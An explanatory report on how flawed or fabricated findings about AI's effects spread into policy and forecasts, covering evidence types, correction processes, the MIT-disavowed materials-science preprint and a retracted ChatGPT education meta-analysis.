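# How unreliable findings about AI's effects spread into forecasts and policy

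## What counts as evidence of AI's effects, and how it can fail

Researchers, companies and public bodies have spent years trying to measure how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work, science, schooling, crime and energy use. Most people meet this research as a headline number, the one figure from a study that others repeat. Journalists report the figure, forecasters build it into models and officials quote it in policy documents, often without going back to the study. Some of these numbers were wrong from the start, while others were right about something narrower than what people later took them to mean.

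One such figure is the prediction that AI will soon generate 90% of online content. An early version appears in *We need to talk about data*, an article by the writer and broadcaster Nina Schick for a British accountancy body. Schick wrote that "some experts" expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and acknowledged that this might be "an ambitious estimate". In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, a podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2021), the figure was "up to 90%" of audiovisual content by the end of the decade, and Schick called it "a really punchy stat". Schick did not name the experts in either passage.

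Europol, the European Union's police agency, then repeated the figure in *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI. There the claim covers all online content, the date is 2026, and the only reference is a book that Schick published in 2020. Two years after Europol's report, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, held a workshop on detecting deepfakes. The workshop report, *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, opens with experts predicting 90% by 2025 and gives no source. The sentences that follow match Europol's almost word for word, so the number probably came from Europol too, and somebody changed the year. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes the estimate to Europol itself.

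Axios mentioned the 90% figure as background to a count by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, which found that AI and humans were producing roughly equal numbers of new online articles. Pew Research Center published a later count in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Pew ran detection software over 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of the pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both counts are far below 90%, but they cover text and Schick's experts were talking about video, so the original prediction remains untested.

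Readers need to know how people measure AI's effects before they can understand how figures like this go wrong and what happens to them, and to the forecasts and policies based on them, once someone checks.

### Kinds of study

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool, then compare the two groups. Since only chance separates the groups at the start, a clear difference at the end is good evidence that the tool caused it. However, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that randomisation cannot establish that the outcome researchers measured stands for the benefit they claim. For example, a trial may show that programmers finish sooner with AI without showing whether their code is any good. The finding also may not hold for other tools, other versions of the same tool, or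 other people and tasks.

Randomized trials of AI have some problems of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including comparison-group members who quietly use a chatbot anyway and developers who update the model partway through the trial. Participants also nearly always know whether they have the AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a trial of AI help in re-running the analyses of 20 published papers. The speedup was statistically significant, but the trial had only five participants, all of them coauthors of the study. The paper discloses this, but a headline would probably leave it out.

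A company that won't assign an AI tool at random may still give it to one office in January and another in June. Researchers can use this staggered rollout to estimate the tool's effect by comparing offices that have it with offices still waiting for it. This works if the order of the rollout had nothing to do with how the offices were already changing. If managers started with their keenest teams, researchers will mistake the effects of the teams' enthusiasm for effects of the tool.

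In an observational study, researchers look for patterns in existing records, such as payrolls or a chatbot company's logs. These records can cover millions of people over several years, far more than any trial, and can reveal changes across a whole economy. But they are much weaker evidence of what caused those changes. If firms that adopt AI grow faster, the AI may be responsible, or those firms may have had better managers or reorganised in the same year. Usage logs also cover only the people who use that product, which creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people studied differ from the people the claim is about.

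Surveys can mislead when the people who answer are unusual, as they would be if the survey went out through a newsletter for AI enthusiasts. A well-run survey is still the simplest way to find out how many people use AI and what they think of it, but it is a poor way to measure how AI affected them, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average. It can detect an effect too small for any single study to establish, and it can show how much results vary. But flaws in the studies carry over into the average, and if the studies define AI use differently or measure different outcomes, the average may not correspond to any specific effect.

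Some headline numbers are engineering estimates rather than findings from studies of people. They are calculated by multiplying assumptions, such as the number of chips in a data centre, the power each chip uses, and an allowance for cooling. When companies publish no measurements, such an estimate may be the best figure available, and it can get the order of magnitude right. But it cannot be more reliable than its inputs, which go out of date as hardware and software change.

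The remaining kind of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can show how AI models compare on those tasks. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) likens it to a clinical lab result, in that it gives abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle. That knowledge is far from showing how a model affects work or health. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that designers of capability benchmarks never meant them to answer questions about effects on people.

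Even the claim about ability can be unreliable. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Only about half offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do harder arithmetic.

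### Kinds of publication

The same study can reach the public in several forms, and the form gives some idea of who has checked it.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before any journal has reviewed it. Servers screen submissions only lightly. The biology server bioRxiv, for instance, refers complaints to the author's institution because it lacks the resources to investigate them, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). A working paper is the rough equivalent in economics, usually in a series that a university or research institute runs. Colleagues may have criticised it at seminars, but no journal has accepted it.

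Institutes and companies decide how much to check the reports they publish, and outsiders can seldom tell how much checking they did. Europol's report drew on workshops with police experts, outside consultation and what it called extensive desk research, but it still included the 90% figure. Companies may also have a product to sell.

A journal article has been through peer review, in which an editor asks outside specialists to read the manuscript and recommend changes or rejection. This is the most demanding check of the four, but people often overrate it. Reviewers judge the argument and the methods as the manuscript describes them. They rarely rerun the analysis and do not normally ask for proof that the data exist. Review can also take a year or more, by which time the AI system in the study may be obsolete, so much of the research on AI's effects is read and used as preprints and reports.

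### Five ways a headline number fails

None of the examples in this list is real.

1. The data cannot be trusted. They may not exist, or may not be what the paper describes, or nobody can establish their provenance: who collected them, where, and with whose permission. A paper reports that AI scheduling cut waiting times by 30% at a hospital that has no record of sharing its data.
2. The categories are wrong, so the count takes in things that do not belong under the label. A consultancy announces that 70% of law firms use AI, having counted every firm with a spam filter.
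3. Somebody misreports the result. A survey finds that 40% of teachers have tried a chatbot once, and the headline is that AI teaches 40% of lessons.
4. The result was sound, but newer systems have overtaken it, or it does not generalise beyond the people and tasks in the study. A careful trial in 2023 finds that a chatbot is no help to translators, and a ministry cites it in 2026 as evidence about that year's models.
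5. The test was contaminated. A model scores 95% on a law exam whose answers had been on the web for a year before its developer trained it.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and a model that has met a question before may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Its score then overstates its ability. Old questions carry more of this risk than new ones, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks. (Researchers who run trials also speak of contamination when the comparison group uses AI. In the cases that follow, the word refers only to test material.)

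A number can fail in more than one of these ways. The main problem with the 90% prediction is that it was misreported, but it also never had any data behind it that an outsider could inspect.

### Checks and corrections

Researchers can preregister a study by filing a dated public record of its hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they know the results. This makes it harder to try twenty outcomes and report only the one that looked impressive, provided that somebody later compares the paper with the plan.

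Other checks come afterwards. Reproduction means rerunning a study's own analysis on its own data, while independent replication means that other people test the same claim with new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, makes the same distinction. Suppose a team finds that 200 pupils learned more with an AI tutor. A second team that reruns the first team's code on the same 200 test scores may find an arithmetic error. But if the first team made up the scores, rerunning the code will give the same answer. Detecting the fabrication takes a data audit, in which someone outside the team checks that the data exist and match the paper's description.

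If a third team recruited new pupils and found no benefit, that would be a failed replication, but it would not prove the first study wrong. The National Academies stress that results can differ because the circumstances did. With AI, the circumstances include the model, and the new pupils' tutor may be a newer product under the same name.

Another check, which falls between these, is reanalysis, in which other analysts make different but defensible choices about how to analyse the original data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large 2026 study of reanalyses in the social and behavioural sciences, by Aczel and colleagues. The analysts reached the same broad conclusion as the original paper in 74% of reanalyses but came close to the original number in only 34%, which is a problem for any study that the public knows by its number.

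When a check finds a serious fault in a study, the next step depends on where the study appeared. A journal can retract a paper, which means formally notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. The definition of retraction in NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from a US standards body for publishers and libraries, covers honest error as well as misconduct. An editor with credible concerns but too little evidence to retract can publish a milder notice called an expression of concern. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, recommends retracting a meta-analysis if its conclusions rely on retracted work, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*.

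COPE wants editors to act as soon as they are convinced, without waiting for a university to finish its inquiry, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, an Auckland researcher whose investigations have led to many retractions, complained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision to retract. A claim keeps circulating during its correction lag, the time between its publication and a public correction.

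Preprints and reports have no journal to retract them. They can only be withdrawn, meaning that the author, the host or an institution removes or disavows the study. What readers can still see afterward depends on the host. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, a withdrawal adds a new version with a stated reason and no full text, while earlier versions stay readable, according to its help page *Withdrawing an article*. bioRxiv stamps "Withdrawn" across the old copies. SSRN, a server that many economists use, takes down the text and abstract if a journal retracts the matching article, under the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*. The publisher Elsevier also uses "withdrawn" for articles that passed peer review but were removed before publication, according to *What are Withdrawn Articles in Press?*.

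### The eight cases

Each of the following cases concerns a claim about what AI does or can do that spread well beyond its source as a number and that somebody then checked in public. The cases are a materials-science paper that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disavowed, a retracted review of ChatGPT in education, the claims that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks and that 95% of company AI pilots fail, a comparison of the electricity behind a chatbot query and a web search, trials of AI help for programmers, contaminated coding tests, and a finding about young workers' jobs. Some of the numbers made AI's effects look too large, and others made them look too small. The original studies were not necessarily bad.

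Choosing cases this way leaves out errors that nobody has caught, and there are probably many. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites work by Brodeur and colleagues, who found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields where authors have to share data and code, and by Tyner and colleagues, who found that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences held up on new data. Those figures are not about AI research, but it would be surprising if a young field with few common standards did much better. The eight cases also lean towards famous claims, which attract sceptics, and towards claims that left enough public evidence for sceptics to check. They can therefore show how errors get in and how people find them, but not what share of the numbers now in circulation are wrong.

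## The materials-science study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT released what looked like some of the best evidence yet that AI speeds up science. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more new materials once they had an AI tool. The paper was only a preprint, but leading economists praised it, and the president of the European Central Bank and a research service of the US Congress both cited it. In May 2025 MIT announced it had no confidence in the data or the research.

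### The experiment as Toner-Rodgers described it

The company, which Toner-Rodgers did not name, supposedly had 1,018 scientists in 221 teams searching for new materials. Its AI tool used graph neural networks, models that represent a material as a network of atoms and bonds. A scientist entered the properties a material should have, such as how much it bends light, and the model proposed structures that might have them. Many proposals would be unstable or useless, so the scientists still had to decide which to make and test.

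According to the paper, the company assigned teams at random to three waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists. The first wave got the tool in May 2022 and the others followed at intervals of about six months. This is a staggered rollout without the usual weakness, because chance set the order. Toner-Rodgers estimated the tool's effect with a standard equation, which looks like this without its time lag:

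yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ωₜ + δDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of materials that team i discovered in month t, α is that team's usual output, ω is whatever affected every team that month, and ε is noise. D is 0 until the team gets the tool and 1 afterwards, so δ is the extra output that comes with the tool. Dividing δ by the average output before the rollout turns it into a percentage.

The paper reported that scientists using the AI model discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. A material counted as discovered when the lab added it to a database of compounds fit for use in products. According to the paper, discoveries and patents rose after five or six months, and prototypes after more than a year. Output rose by 81% among scientists who had previously been in the top tenth, but hardly at all among the bottom third. Toner-Rodgers attributed most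 of the difference to the best scientists' ability to tell which of the model's suggestions were worth testing, while others wasted time on poor ones. The paper also reported a survey, with 447 responses, in which 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their work than before.

### Why economists believed it

A company that assigns a new tool at random and records its scientists' work for four years is about as good a setting as an economist can hope for. Toner-Rodgers also addressed the obvious objections. The paper reported gains in both quality and novelty, which countered the concern that the tool produced more materials but worse ones, or only slight variations on old ones. To check whether teams with the tool had gained at the expense of competing teams without it, Toner-Rodgers compared each team only with teams in other specialities, and reported that the estimates barely changed.

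The finding was also interesting because it went against the views of two MIT economists. Early workplace studies had found that chatbots helped the weakest workers most, and David Autor, a labour economist, hoped that AI could narrow gaps in income. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, doubted that AI would do much for productivity. Both were delighted by the study. Autor said "I was floored," and Acemoglu told the Wall Street Journal "It's fantastic" (Lahart, *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, 2024).

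In November 2025, the same newspaper published Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, which attributes the paper's success partly to a department where people assumed their colleagues were honest, and partly to economists' demand for data on AI. Toner-Rodgers told people that a former classmate worked at the company and had mentioned the experiment. This wasn't unusual, because companies often let academics study them on condition of anonymity. But the anonymity left outside readers with only Toner-Rodgers's word that the experiment had happened.

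The paper quickly attracted attention. Marginal Revolution (2024), a widely read economics blog, posted the abstract in November. That month Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main US economics research organisation, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Toner-Rodgers had also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's top journals, and his website claimed that the editors had invited a revised version.

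### The warning signs

The first known complaint came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who emailed Autor and Acemoglu on 5 January 2025 to question the paper's integrity. According to Dugan and Lahart, Elkan thought the technology sounded too good for 2022 and wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it.

Ben Shindel, a blogger with a background in materials science, gave a longer list of problems in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, published in The BS Detector on the day of MIT's announcement. Shindel admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. Some items on the list are stronger than others.

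Shindel's first doubts were about the company. Few firms employ a thousand people to discover materials, and fewer still spread them across fields as this one did, with 32% of the scientists working on metals and alloys, 25% on biomaterials, 24% on polymers and 19% on ceramics and glasses. Shindel could think of only four candidates (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none of them fitted well. It was also unclear why a company would run such an elaborate trial on its own staff and then give the data to a first-year student. These doubts are a good reason to ask for proof that the trial happened, but they don't show that it was invented, because companies do sometimes run trials like this and share the data with academics.

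Shindel also found the results too clean. Everything that Toner-Rodgers measured moved in a sensible direction, and almost everything was statistically significant. The headline effect of 44% is large enough that it might well show up clearly in a trial of this size, but the 17% rise in prototypes is harder to believe. Before the rollout the scientists averaged about 0.15 prototypes a year each, or roughly 150 for the whole lab, so a 17% rise would add about 26. If prototypes come along independently, two yearly totals will often differ by 18 or so through luck. A rise of 26 would not be surprising even if the tool did nothing, yet Shindel reports that Toner-Rodgers put the probability of getting such a result by chance below one in a thousand. A sceptical reader could have done this calculation in November 2024, though it is rough, and a lab with steadier output would vary less.

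The paper contains other inconsistencies. In the results on material quality, one estimate of 0.0014 has a standard error of 0.008 but is marked as significant at the 5% level. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at that level, and this one is less than a fifth of it. The 44% figure is an estimate for the last five months of the sample, in 2024. According to the paper's schedule, every team had by then had the tool for more than half a year, so it is unclear which teams served as the comparison. Honest researchers make mistakes too, and none of these problems would have shown that the data were false.

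Shindel's third objection, about novelty, needed more specialised knowledge. To show that the AI-designed materials were new in kind, Toner-Rodgers compared their atomic structures with those of more than 150,000 known materials and gave each one a similarity score. Shindel pointed out that a new alloy would differ from older alloys by a very different amount than a new polymer would from older polymers. Averaging the scores therefore makes sense only after putting them on a common scale, which Toner-Rodgers did not mention doing. Shindel also found it hard to believe that an economics student could have done such a difficult analysis alone, and thought that the spread of scores looked suspiciously like a graph in an earlier paper about drugs.

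This objection is partly wrong, because Toner-Rodgers applied the measure only to crystals, which supposedly made up 64% of the materials. But the novelty analysis covers 651 scientists, also 64% of the total. The paper reports that some kinds of material yielded more discoveries per scientist than others, so there is no reason for the two shares to match, though it could be a coincidence.

The paper also claimed that the company dismissed 3% of its researchers in the final month of the study. Those with the weakest judgment reportedly had almost a 10% chance of being dismissed or reassigned, compared with less than 2% for everyone else. This supported the paper's main argument without affecting its other results, because the main analysis excluded that month. Shindel thought this was far too convenient. It is the weakest evidence on the list, since companies do lay people off, and a firm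 that had just learned which skills mattered might well act on that knowledge.

The last sign was a web address, corningresearch.com. It was the only sign that readers could not have found in the paper, and Shindel learned of it only after drafting the post. On 31 January 2025 Corning, a maker of glass and ceramics, complained about the address to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that handles disputes over domain names. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He did not respond to the complaint, and Corning won control of the address. Shindel suggested that Toner-Rodgers might have used it to send himself emails that seemed to come from the company, but nobody has shown publicly that he did. This is still by far the most serious sign, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a student to own that address.

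### What MIT found and what others infer

MIT has disclosed very little. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on 16 May 2025, it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. It did not name the author but said he was no longer at MIT. It also said that student privacy law and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. The statement refers to "misconduct" without describing any, and MIT has never announced that the data were invented.

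Others have gone further. Shindel called the work "entirely fraudulent" and thought it most likely that Toner-Rodgers had made up all the data. Dugan and Lahart wrote that he appeared to have invented the entire study, and they had some evidence that MIT did not mention. Corning and 3M, the two companies that Elkan had thought large enough, both told the reporters that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The reporters also obtained two early drafts. The reported number of teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 by September, and the reported share of idea generation that the AI had taken over fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Authors do revise their samples and definitions, so the drafts alone prove little, but an error of 200 in the number of teams in a company would be strange.

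Toner-Rodgers gave a different account privately, in a WhatsApp message to other students in May 2025. He wrote that he had worked with real data from a large materials company, but that the company had wanted to pull out and he had then faked an agreement allowing him to use the data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty" and wrote that it would have been better to abandon the paper. He did not answer the newspaper's calls and messages.

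Even if that account is true, he would have used the data without permission and forged a document to hide it, so their provenance is unreliable. If it is false, there may have been no experiment at all. Either way, outsiders cannot check the 44% figure, and neither the paper nor MIT's findings about it show whether AI helps materials scientists.

### Citations during a confidential review

Autor and Acemoglu began looking into the matter after Elkan's email, and in early February MIT opened a confidential review. Outsiders could not have known this. Some of MIT's own staff probably didn't know about the complaint either, because on 10 January, five days after the email, its school of humanities, arts and social sciences publicised the newspaper coverage in Daniel's *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (2025). Toner-Rodgers also kept promoting the paper, presenting it at a Materials Research Society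 workshop in March.

On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan briefings to members of Congress, included the study in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in Frankfurt that early studies had found the largest gains among lower-skilled workers, but that newer ones on complex tasks such as scientific research "tell a different story". Her speech, *The transformative power of AI* (2025), cites Toner-Rodgers for scientific research. That same week Todd (2025) used the study in a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most knowledge work, in *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

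| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Toner-Rodgers presents early results at an MIT lunch seminar |
| Late November 2024 | The preprint begins to circulate |
| 24 December 2024 | Toner-Rodgers posts it on arXiv |
| 29 December 2024 | The Wall Street Journal reports Acemoglu's and Autor's praise |
| 5 January 2025 | Elkan writes to the two professors |
| 31 January 2025 | Corning complains about the web address |
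| Early February 2025 | MIT begins its confidential review |
| 27 March 2025 | The Congressional Research Service summarises the study |
| 1 April 2025 | Lagarde cites it |
| 5 April 2025 | 80,000 Hours publishes Todd's forecast |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT disavows the paper |
| 16–20 May 2025 | The Congressional Research Service revises its note |

The correction lag was just under six months, and the two professors knew of doubts about the paper for more than four of them. MIT had reasons to be careful, since an accusation against a student might have been wrong, but its eventual statement warned readers without disclosing what the review had found. A journal could have published an expression of concern in the meantime, whereas MIT could not withdraw the preprint itself. It understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told Toner-Rodgers to do so. When he had not, it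 wrote to arXiv directly.

### What happened to the citations

The Congressional Research Service quickly revised its note. The new version is dated 16 May, the day of MIT's statement, but the PDF's electronic signature is from the morning of 20 May, so it may have taken four days to appear.

The two versions reach different conclusions. In the March version, the author, Elizabeth Weber Handwerker, summarised three studies. In two of them, AI had helped less experienced programmers and customer-service agents the most, but in the third it had helped already productive scientists more. Handwerker thought differences between the tools probably explained the contrast, and that it showed how much remained unknown about which workers AI would affect most. The section on the scientists also included the layoffs.

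In the May version, the Congressional Research Service kept two studies, both of which found that AI favours less experienced workers. It added a paragraph at the end disclosing that an earlier version had summarised the paper, and quoting the warning against relying on it. This is a proper correction, and better than silently deleting the section. But it does not mention that the overall conclusion has changed, which readers can discover only by comparing the two versions. The May version also keeps the remark about how much is still unknown, which in March followed from a disagreement between the studies, even though the two remaining studies agree.

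The ECB seems to have done nothing. A copy of Lagarde's speech saved on 7 July 2026, almost 14 months after MIT's statement, still carries the reference with no correction. The ECB could have added a line to the footnote while reasonably leaving the speech as Lagarde delivered it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger who had written about the study in February, added a notice about MIT's statement to the post.

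The footnote supports Lagarde's prediction that inequality in the labour market would probably increase even if AI mostly helped workers and replaced few of them, because the most skilled would gain the most. The speech cites two other studies for that pattern, one on running a business and one on investing, so the prediction does not depend on Toner-Rodgers alone, but there is less evidence for it than the speech presented.

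Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because of this kind of influence. In MIT's statement, they wrote that the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science", although they did not name any projections. No forecast that used the 44% in its calculations seems to have come to light. The closest is Todd's, which mentioned the gain of about 80% among top researchers as an example of how AI was already helping science, but was based on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. 80,000 Hours has since revised and retitled the article. The newer version, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, still concludes that AGI will probably arrive by around 2030 or else progress will slow significantly.

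## The retracted review of ChatGPT and student learning

Unlike Toner-Rodgers's data, the evidence behind the review of ChatGPT and student learning was public. The paper had also passed peer review, but the journal still took almost a year to retract it.

On 6 May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, published *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. The paper was a meta-analysis of 51 studies published between November 2022 and February 2025. Its main result was an effect size of 0.867 for learning performance, which Wang and Fan called large. They also reported effect sizes of 0.456 for learning perception, roughly how students feel about their learning, and 0.457 for higher-order thinking, such as problem-solving.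 The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026.

### How a meta-analysis pools studies

Studies of learning use different tests, so it makes no sense to average the raw marks. Meta-analysts first convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with ChatGPT − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual students' scores spread around the average. If students with ChatGPT average 75 marks, students without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. Wang and Fan used Hedges' g, which is d reduced slightly to correct for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.867 puts the average student with ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of students without it. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) points out that an effect this large would make ChatGPT more effective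 than intelligent tutoring systems, which developers build solely for teaching.

The next step is a weighted average, in which precise studies count for more:

pooled g = Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty in study i's result, which depends mostly on how many students took part. With 35 students in each group, chance can easily move a result by half a standard deviation in either direction. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi noticed that 33 of the studies Wang and Fan analyzed had fewer than 35 students in the group using ChatGPT, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

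The other term, τ², measures heterogeneity, or how much the true effect varies from study to study. If τ² is zero, all the studies estimate the same effect, and the largest ones get the most weight. The studies get nearly equal weight when τ² is large, and the average may not describe any of them. Four invented studies with 100 students each show how this can happen.

| Invented study | What it compared | g |
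|---|---|---|
| A | Essays written with ChatGPT and essays written without it | 2.2 |
| B | A translation test in which only one group could use ChatGPT | 1.6 |
| C | ChatGPT feedback plus two extra hours of teaching, against ordinary lessons | 0.4 |
| D | Homework with or without ChatGPT, then a closed-book exam for everyone | −0.2 |

With equal weights, the average effect is 1.0, larger than Wang and Fan's. But A and B measured what ChatGPT can write, and C didn't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra teaching. Only D tested whether students had learned more from using ChatGPT, and they had learned slightly less. The margin of error is about 0.2 either way if an analyst assumes that all four studies measured the same effect, and about 1 if the analyst allows the effect to differ between studies. Readers can tell from the wider margin that the studies disagree, but not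 that three of them measured something else.

### The 51 studies

The real collection had the same problem. Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies in Wang and Fan's review and in a similar review by Deng and colleagues, which reported an effect of 0.70. Of Wang and Fan's 51 articles, one was a duplicate, one had been retracted, one did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was another meta-analysis. In two more, students never used ChatGPT themselves. That left 46 comparisons.

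Only 36 of the 46 tested learning directly, such as with an exam or a marked essay. The others relied on measures such as students' reports of their motivation or confidence. In eight of the 36, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Lawson and colleagues liken this to an open-book exam, where higher marks show little about what students have learned.

They also asked whether the two groups had received the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly met all three conditions. Seventeen clearly failed at least one, usually because the ChatGPT group got some help, such as feedback, that the other group did not get from anyone. The remaining 26 gave too little information to tell. Some of those may have been good experiments that were poorly described, so we can't conclude that 43 of the 46 were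 flawed. But a reviewer who can't tell what the control group did can't attribute the difference to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT in Education*, by Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues, had made much the same objection to Deng's review, warning that mixing up a technology with a teaching method can make an effect impossible to interpret.

Wang and Fan's review reached similar answers to Deng's, but 31 of its 51 articles were also in Deng's, so it largely counted the same studies again. Tuomi found that Wang and Fan had even copied Deng's search terms, including the spelling mistakes, as 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) reports.

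Publication bias is another problem. Researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to accept, a study that finds a benefit than one that finds nothing, so published studies overstate the average effect. Analysts can estimate the distortion by checking, for example, whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. The preprint *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* estimated the distortion in Wang and Fan's data and found that, after correction, all three effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there is none.

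### The complaint and the retraction notice

Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, spotted the paper within a day or two of publication. Less than a month later, Williamson called it "methodologically flawed, overhyped and misleading" in a blog post, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). Williamson's main criticism was that Wang and Fan had combined weak studies, many from disreputable journals, whose methods and participants were too different to compare. Williamson also thought it implausible that researchers could have run, reviewed and published dozens of good studies within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release. The timing is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove much on its own, because a good experiment can take only a few weeks of lessons, and at least one large school trial from 2023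 had produced a public draft by the following summer.

The journal acted on a more specific complaint from Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, who had checked the paper's numbers. Their preprint, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, lists numerous errors in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faults in the analysis. When two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan did not resolve these problems, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic asked the editors to consider retraction.

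According to Plagiarism Today, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic objected that the paper was inconsistent about how many studies it included and did not weight them properly. They also argued that its forest plot, the chart that shows each study's result and the pooled average, showed an effect on learning performance closer to 0.5 than to 0.867. If so, the headline number was far too high, regardless of any flaws in the underlying studies, and a peer reviewer could have noticed by comparing the text with the chart.

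According to the journal's notice, as quoted by 404 Media, the editor retracted the paper because "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined confidence in the analysis and conclusions, and Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. Downes (2026), an education blogger, quoted the same wording in late April. The journal later changed the notice. The text that De Martin (2026), in *Retraction Note*, forwarded to an Italian mailing list credits Ingebrigtsen and Lukic with raising the concerns first.

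Neither version identifies the discrepancies, so readers can't tell which of the two critics' points the editor accepted. The notice contains no accusation of misconduct, no corrected figure, and no conclusion about whether ChatGPT helps students.

### How far the number travelled

In their conclusion, Wang and Fan suggested that governments could "introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education", and recommended using it in science courses, language learning and academic writing. Education-technology companies and commentators shared the paper widely, especially on LinkedIn, and Forbes put it on a list of AI papers everyone should read.

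Many people also thought the review had appeared in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious science journals. *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* is a separate journal that shares a publisher and website with *Nature*. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improvements in human life, reproduced the abstract and credited it to *Nature*. GovTech made the same mistake in its story about the retraction and had to correct it.

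Counts of the paper's influence differ because they measure different things. GovTech took its numbers from the journal's website, which showed 492,000 accesses, 270 citations and an Altmetric score of 1,025. Accesses are page visits, so they include people who read only the abstract and count some readers more than once. The Altmetric score is a weighted tally of mentions on social media, in the news and elsewhere, and critical mentions raise it too. Ars Technica's *Influential study touting ChatGPT in education retracted over red flags* gives 262 citations in other papers, which is close enough to 270 that it may be an earlier reading of the same counter. Plagiarism Today reports over 500 citations without naming a database, and that figure could come from a broader index such as Google Scholar, which also counts preprints and theses. None of these totals separates papers that relied on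 the 0.867 from papers that criticised it.

Williamson told 404 Media that the paper had almost 400,000 accesses within a month. If so, about four-fifths of the visits came in the first month of the 351 days between publication and retraction. Most of the people who would ever open the paper had already done so when the retraction notice appeared.

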